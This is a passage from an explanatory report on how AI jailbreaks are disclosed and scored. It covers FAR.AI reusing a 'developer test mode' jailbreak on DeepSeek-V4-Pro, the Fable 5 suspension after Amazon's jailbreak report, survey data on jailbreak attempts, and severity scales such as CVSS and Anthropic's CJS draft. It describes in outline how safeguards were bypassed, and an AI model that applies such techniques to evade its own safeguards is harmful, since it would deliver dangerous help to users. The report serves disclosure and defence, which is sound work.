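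Developers have reasons for these limits. Google's is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes a programme built around individual reports a poor fit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. To protect users, OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details of the security flaws it does accept private until it has a solution. The argument for secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks, because customers can't update a hosted model themselves. When someone publishes a flaw in the hospital's records program, the hospital learns that it needs to install an update, but publishing the exact prompt for a jailbreak before a fix mainly helps attackers.

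Secrecy is harder to justify after a fix, because other developers may have the same weakness, and a hospital choosing between models would want to know how often each has failed and how quickly its developer responded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers stay silent partly to protect their reputations, and perhaps also because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff. They offer no direct evidence that these motives explain why any particular report went unanswered, and they have a stake in the matter because they find and report jailbreaks themselves.

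Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their severity criteria, accept reports all year, share jailbreak data with one another and narrow their non-disclosure agreements. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and warn governments and other affected developers sooner. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once and coordinate publication. It would be based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the CERT process, but the tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

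The clearing house would also publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and how long they took to fix. Those figures would show how developers handle the flaws they hear about, but not how many attackers had found the same flaws without reporting them.

### A jailbreak that outlived its model

A vulnerability can be fixed only if somebody is in a position to apply the fix. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused all of the team's direct harmful requests. The team then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak, which pretends to switch the model into a developer's test mode without restrictions, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150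 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time.

Moving from version 4.2 to 4.3 removed the flaw in the hospital's case, but here a customer who moved to the newer model would still have the old flaw. The team ran its tests through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still add a filter, but DeepSeek can't recall or repair the copies that people have downloaded. A report to the developer would protect only some users, so FAR.AI publishes vulnerabilities that nobody can patch. Struppek and colleagues show that the attack requires little skill, which makes widespread use plausible, but they did not measure how many people have used it.

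### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a single jailbreak report led the US government to restrict a commercial model. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the developer's own account.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5. Fable 5 was released to everyone, with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block cybersecurity requests. Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

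Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and on June 12 ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

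ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that the government cited national security concerns about a potential jailbreak. Axios reported a more specific worry that the jailbreak got around broad safeguards covering chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive*. Anthropic's June 12 statement, summarised in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), described a narrow technique that had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. If Axios was right, the two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak could do as well as how much it mattered. Anthropic's account does not include Amazon's view of how serious the finding was.

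Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak would have given an attacker no capability they could not get elsewhere. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, and many of them, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also warned that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially stop the release of new models.

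Anthropic was judging its own product while its most powerful models were offline, so it had a strong interest in this result. Anyone with Amazon's report can easily check the comparison by giving the same tasks to the weaker models, and Anthropic reviewed the evidence with both Amazon and the government. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. The same model without most of its safeguards was considered too dangerous for general release, so a small gap in those safeguards might reasonably worry a government even if the first thing researchers obtained through it was harmless. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos 5, but it is difficult to show that no variation of the technique could.

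Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter to Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

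This outcome doesn't settle who was right about the risk. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (The Next Web) reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, the new classifier removed very little risk, since an attacker could use one of them instead, while programmers face extra refusals. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared severity scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic's account of the dispute doesn't estimate how likely anyone was to use the technique.

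### Why the records give no likelihood

Such an estimate would need a count of attempts, and none of these records contains one. They contain only the reports that people chose to submit and organisations chose to accept. If a developer receives 40 jailbreak reports one year and 80 the next, attacks may have doubled, or the developer may have started paying for reports. A company that gives people no way to report vulnerabilities may have no reports, however vulnerable its model is.

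Counting attempts would not be enough either, because many people who try to get past a refusal intend no harm. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed UK adults in June and July 2024. From a representative sample of 3,270 people, they recruited 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of those who answered the question, 231, or about 28%, had tried at least once to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. They gave three motives about equally often: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and looking for specific information. One respondent, for example, was writing a book with a gory scene.

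Just over a third of the original sample used chatbots weekly, so if the 28% held for all of them, about one UK adult in ten had tried something like a jailbreak by mid-2024. The survey relies on self-reports, counts anyone who argued with a mistaken refusal, and didn't measure whether the attempts worked. But it suggests that ordinary users could easily outnumber attackers in any log of jailbreak attempts. Suppose 10,000 people a month try to get past a model's refusals about poisons, and ten of them mean harm. If a joke spreads online and the total rises to 15,000, recorded jailbreaking increases by 50% while the number of dangerous users stays at ten.

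Grosse and Ebert also asked about habits that could expose people to attacks like EchoLeak. Among those who used chatbots at work, 12% both gave them material that someone else had created and connected them to other programs, such as email or a calendar. This figure is useful to an assessor as a measure of opportunity, but an attacker still has to plant something in the material.

Some people do use jailbreaks to cause harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. These cases show that the likelihood is not zero, but to estimate a yearly probability, we would also need to know how many groups tried and failed, and how many succeeded unnoticed. Developers probably have the best data on this, in their logs of the requests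 that their classifiers block. But those logs would not include attacks that the classifiers fail to recognise, or anything people do with a downloaded model on their own machines.

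## What severity scales do with LLM attacks

A developer that receives 40 jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first, even if it can't tell how many attackers know the techniques. For ordinary software, organisations often decide using a severity score, usually CVSS. CVSS works well for some LLM attacks and very badly for others, because it counts only three kinds of harm: loss of confidentiality (someone reads data they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters data) and availability (a system stops working).

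### How CVSS reaches a score

In version 3.1, a rater grades each kind of harm as none, low or high, and the standard converts the grades to 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The rater then combines them:

$$1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)$$

This has the same form as the formula for the probability of at least one success in several attempts, but the inputs are fixed weights, not probabilities. In the simplest case, the rater multiplies the result by 6.42 and adds up to 3.9 points for ease of attack. The flaw in the hospital's records program exposes all the data and does nothing else, so its harm is 0.56 × 6.42, or about 3.6. It also gets the full 3.9 points for ease of attack, which brings the score to 7.5. If the rater grades all three harms as none, the score is 0, however easy the attack.

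Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The user has not read anyone else's data, altered a record or interrupted the service, so the CVSS score is 0. A rater could argue that breaking the chatbot's rules is a small loss of integrity, which would raise the score to 5.3, in the "Medium" band. But then a jailbreak that produced only a crude joke would also score 5.3. CVSS does not count harm that a person later does elsewhere with the text.

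An injection that leaks a mailbox is a loss of confidentiality, so it scores high. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, and several readings of such a leak lead to scores in that region:

| Reading of an injection that exposes a mailbox | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|
| The harm stays within the assistant, and the attacker alters nothing | 7.5 |
| The harm spreads to another system, and the attacker alters nothing | 8.6 |
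| The harm spreads, and the attacker can also alter some data | 9.3 |
| As in the row above, but the attack works only if the victim does something | 8.2 |

The last row matters for EchoLeak because the attack succeeds only when the victim asks Copilot a related question. Raters must judge whether that counts as the victim taking part, and their answer changes the score by 1.1 points. The attack rates at least "High" under every reading. These differences between raters are small compared with the gap between the mailbox and the nerve agent, and that gap comes from the design of the scale.

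### An early test of four scoring systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for this kind of mismatch across a wider range of attacks. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, backdoors and attempts to copy a model. They scored each attack with CVSS and three other systems. DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating, which comes from a security non-profit called the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, give numerical scores. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) sorts flaws into categories to help an organisation decide how urgently to respond.

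Scoring everything by hand could have taken experts months or years, so the researchers used three LLM services (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI). They averaged the three answers for each factor and reviewed the reasoning themselves. They measured how much each factor varied across the attacks. For numerical factors they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For categories they used entropy, which is zero when every attack falls into the same category.

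The scores varied little from attack to attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the factors are unsuitable for LLM attacks, particularly factors with a fixed list of values, such as those in CVSS. Factors with more general wording distinguished between the attacks better.

But some of the uniformity may have come from the raters. Averaging hides disagreement. If the three models grade one attack 2, 5 and 8 and another 5, 5 and 5, both average 5. The researchers checked their method on nine known software flaws, and the models' CVSS answers matched the published ones completely for seven. One of the two mismatches concerned the privileges an attacker needs, which alone would move the score from 7.2 to 9.8. Under SSVC, the models matched the published answers completely for only one flaw, although they got 27 of the 36 individual answers right.

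The researchers call this close agreement and attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. That could explain two of the nine wrong SSVC answers, where attackers may have lost interest in an old flaw. It explains the others less convincingly, such as those on whether an attacker gains partial or total control. The check may also overstate the models' accuracy, because the flaws date from 2014 to 2019 and the models could have seen the published scores in training. They could not have done so for the 56 new attacks.

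Some uniformity in the scores would also be correct. Attackers can send most of these prompts over a network, so a factor for network access should hardly vary, just as it would among 56 flaws in websites. Scoring 56 ordinary flaws with the same three models would have shown how much variation to expect. The CVSS formula is sufficient reason to attribute the result for jailbreaks to the scale, but the study's results don't separate the effect of the scales from that of the raters for the other types of attack.

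### Scales built for AI

One response is to score jailbreaks on what they produce and how widely they work. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes a score from 0 to 10. The range of models and vendors affected makes up 40% of the score, flexibility across subjects 30% and the danger of the output 30%. Because the parts are added together, a technique that works on every model and subject but produces nothing dangerous could still score 7.

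Anthropic chose a different starting point for the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it published as an early draft in July 2026. The draft rates a jailbreak mainly by its capability gain over existing tools. It has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is highest when the output matches the work of an expert, or greatly speeds up experts, and could do severe harm. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
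- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with LLMs an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

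The rater adds the four scores and converts the total to one of five bands: None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the rater may raise the calculated band but never lower it. A rater might raise it because the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or because no fix is likely soon.

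The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have had a high capability gain. The same jailbreak today would produce identical model behaviour, but its gain would be zero and it would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. Log4Shell's CVSS base score has stayed at 10 because it describes the flaw, not what a model adds to an attacker's abilities.

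In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale resembles CVSS and covers capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These are close to three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

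OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) has a wider scope, covering poisoned training data and manipulated models as well as jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written in July 2026 by one of the system's founding members, describes version 0.8. AIVSS focuses first on agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages. It produces a numerical score using an online calculator, and its developers have also connected it to the SSVC method.

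### The moving baseline

Measuring capability gain against existing tools avoids wasted effort, because a developer has little reason to rush to fix a jailbreak that only reproduces what a free scanner does. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its safeguards. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but regards finding easier ones as low-risk because defenders need to find them too.

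A jailbreak's severity score can fall while the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose only one model can write a certain kind of attack, and a jailbreak that unlocks this ability is rated Critical. A month later, another company releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The jailbreak drops to CJS-0, although many more people can now carry out the attack. The new score is a reasonable measure of whether fixing the jailbreak would help, but not of how much risk the public faces.

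The score also depends on which tools the baseline includes. If two models have the same dangerous ability and someone has jailbroken both, each could count as an available tool when a rater scores the other, and both jailbreaks would get a zero. Fixing only one would achieve little, as the zero suggests, but fixing both would achieve a lot. Excluding jailbroken models from the baseline would avoid this result, but it would also ignore tools that attackers have. Before the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale, its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question.

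Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tested models on 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. An attacker can therefore get a good deal of help from an open-weight model without a jailbreak. But that help isn't necessarily competent, so to judge how much a jailbreak of a closed model adds, a rater would still have to compare the quality of the two models' answers.

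Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 during the June suspension relied on this kind of comparison with weaker models. If Anthropic was right, the draft would rate Amazon's finding CJS-0. The scale turns Anthropic's argument into a rule. That rule may be right, but a government worried about what else the same technique could unlock would probably not accept it without an independent test of capability gain.

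### Adding scores from different axes

Adding the four scores works only if a point means roughly the same on every axis. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, so both start in the same band.

Adding the points would be correct if every point, on any axis, multiplied the danger by the same amount. If that amount were three, both jailbreaks would be $3^4 = 81$ times as dangerous as the starting level. The exponential bands suggest that Anthropic assumes something like this. But if a point of capability gain triples the danger and a point on any other axis only doubles it, the first jailbreak is still at 81, while the second is at $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$. Only data on real misuse could show which multipliers are right. The rule that lets raters raise a score may correct some sums that are too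 low, but it can't correct those that are too high.

Because the scale emphasizes experts, a jailbreak that helps ten experts work faster can earn the top score for capability gain, while one that brings 10,000 novices up to the level of an ordinary criminal would score lower. Which jailbreak is worse depends on how many people in each group intend harm, which the scale doesn't measure. It does rate ease of weaponization and discoverability, which brings it closer to a measure of risk than CVSS base scores are, but these ratings describe what an attacker could do without estimating whether anyone will try.

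### What the scales leave out, and who writes them

Resilient Cyber objects that the draft leaves out what the jailbroken system can access. The same technique could work on a customer service chatbot and on an agent that controls a company's servers, and it would get the same score for both. This criticism is fair when customers use the scale, but less so when the developer does, because the developer has to fix the model for everyone. The hospital would have to add its own assessment of what its assistant can read and do. Resilient Cyber doubts that most organisations would do this, since most never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances.

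The CJS scale also covers only cyber misuse, so it does not apply to the nerve agent jailbreak that scores 0 under CVSS. It also excludes techniques that reveal a model's hidden instructions. Anthropic does not consider this a cybersecurity risk and publishes the instructions for its own models. However, the flaw in OpsTree REMS received a CVE entry because it let users extract such instructions. Both decisions can be reasonable, because another company's instructions might contain confidential information.

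Resilient Cyber argues that people will be reluctant to trust a severity scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates, and suggests that an organisation such as OWASP maintain it instead. The ban on lowering a calculated score gives some protection, since a developer can't change a High to a Medium at the end. But the developer can still influence the inputs, above all by deciding that capability gain is zero. Moving the work to OWASP would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the founding members of OWASP's AIVSS include people from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as from NIST and the US National Security Agency.

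The case for a rough shared scale is that people already compare jailbreaks without one. On July 10, ten days after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a British agency had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that unlocked dangerous cyber abilities. Kahn described them as apparently no less severe than the jailbreaks that had prompted the controls. Without agreed criteria, a reader can't tell whether "severe" refers to what the jailbreaks unlocked, how many tasks they worked on or how easy they were to use. With the CJS axes, the two sides in the Fable 5 dispute could at least have identified capability gain as the point of disagreement and tested it. A published scale would also partly answer Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who object that developers grade reports by criteria that outsiders can't see.

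That is a good argument for using the scale to describe jailbreaks and decide which to fix first. It doesn't justify treating a band as an estimate of risk or attaching automatic consequences to it, such as suspending a model at CJS-4. The US government attached deadlines to CVSS scores, and that history is a warning against doing something similar here.

### The US government's retreat from CVSS deadlines

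Federal agencies used to set priorities for fixing flaws largely by CVSS severity. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive issued on June 10, replaced that approach with four questions:

1. Is the affected system publicly exposed?
2. Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

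The answers determine how long agencies have to fix a flaw. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reports that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must also check whether attackers have already got in. They can sometimes leave low-risk flaws until a system's next major upgrade. Agencies have until about December 7, 2026 to meet the new deadlines in every case. CISA (2026) suggests that other organisations could use the approach.

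Resilient Cyber describes this as a move from CVSS to SSVC, the categorising method that Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested. The directive's four questions closely resemble the version of SSVC that SecurityWeek describes, but they add public exposure and leave out the effects on an organisation's essential work and on people's wellbeing. This makes them easier to answer, but they miss some of what makes a flaw harmful. A security executive quoted by Mascellino said that knowing attackers use a flaw is only half the job, and that the other half is knowing "whether it matters in your environment".

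The directive shows that CISA, after years of experience with ordinary software, no longer considers a severity label enough to decide what to fix first. There is far less experience with jailbreak scales. This does not show that severity scores are useless, since the question about control is itself a measure of severity, and CVSS was never presented as a measure of risk.

Agencies couldn't simply apply the four questions to jailbreaks, either. CISA publishes answers to three of them for every flaw with a CVE identifier, but most jailbreaks don't have one. The question about control has the same gap as CVSS, because someone who gets weapons instructions from a chatbot gains no control over the system. The questions fit EchoLeak much better, because it had a CVE identifier and gave the attacker access to data.

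For ordinary software, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) also provides a partial substitute for the likelihood that severity scores leave out. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE entry within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS draws on more than 1,400 features, with data from companies that monitor attacks, and that it can match the protection of a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the work. An EPSS score differs from the hospital's 20% because it covers attacks anywhere and doesn't account for what the hospital has to lose. But people can check its forecasts against later attacks. Building an equivalent for jailbreaks would first require a stable way to identify each jailbreak and a record of which ones attackers had used.
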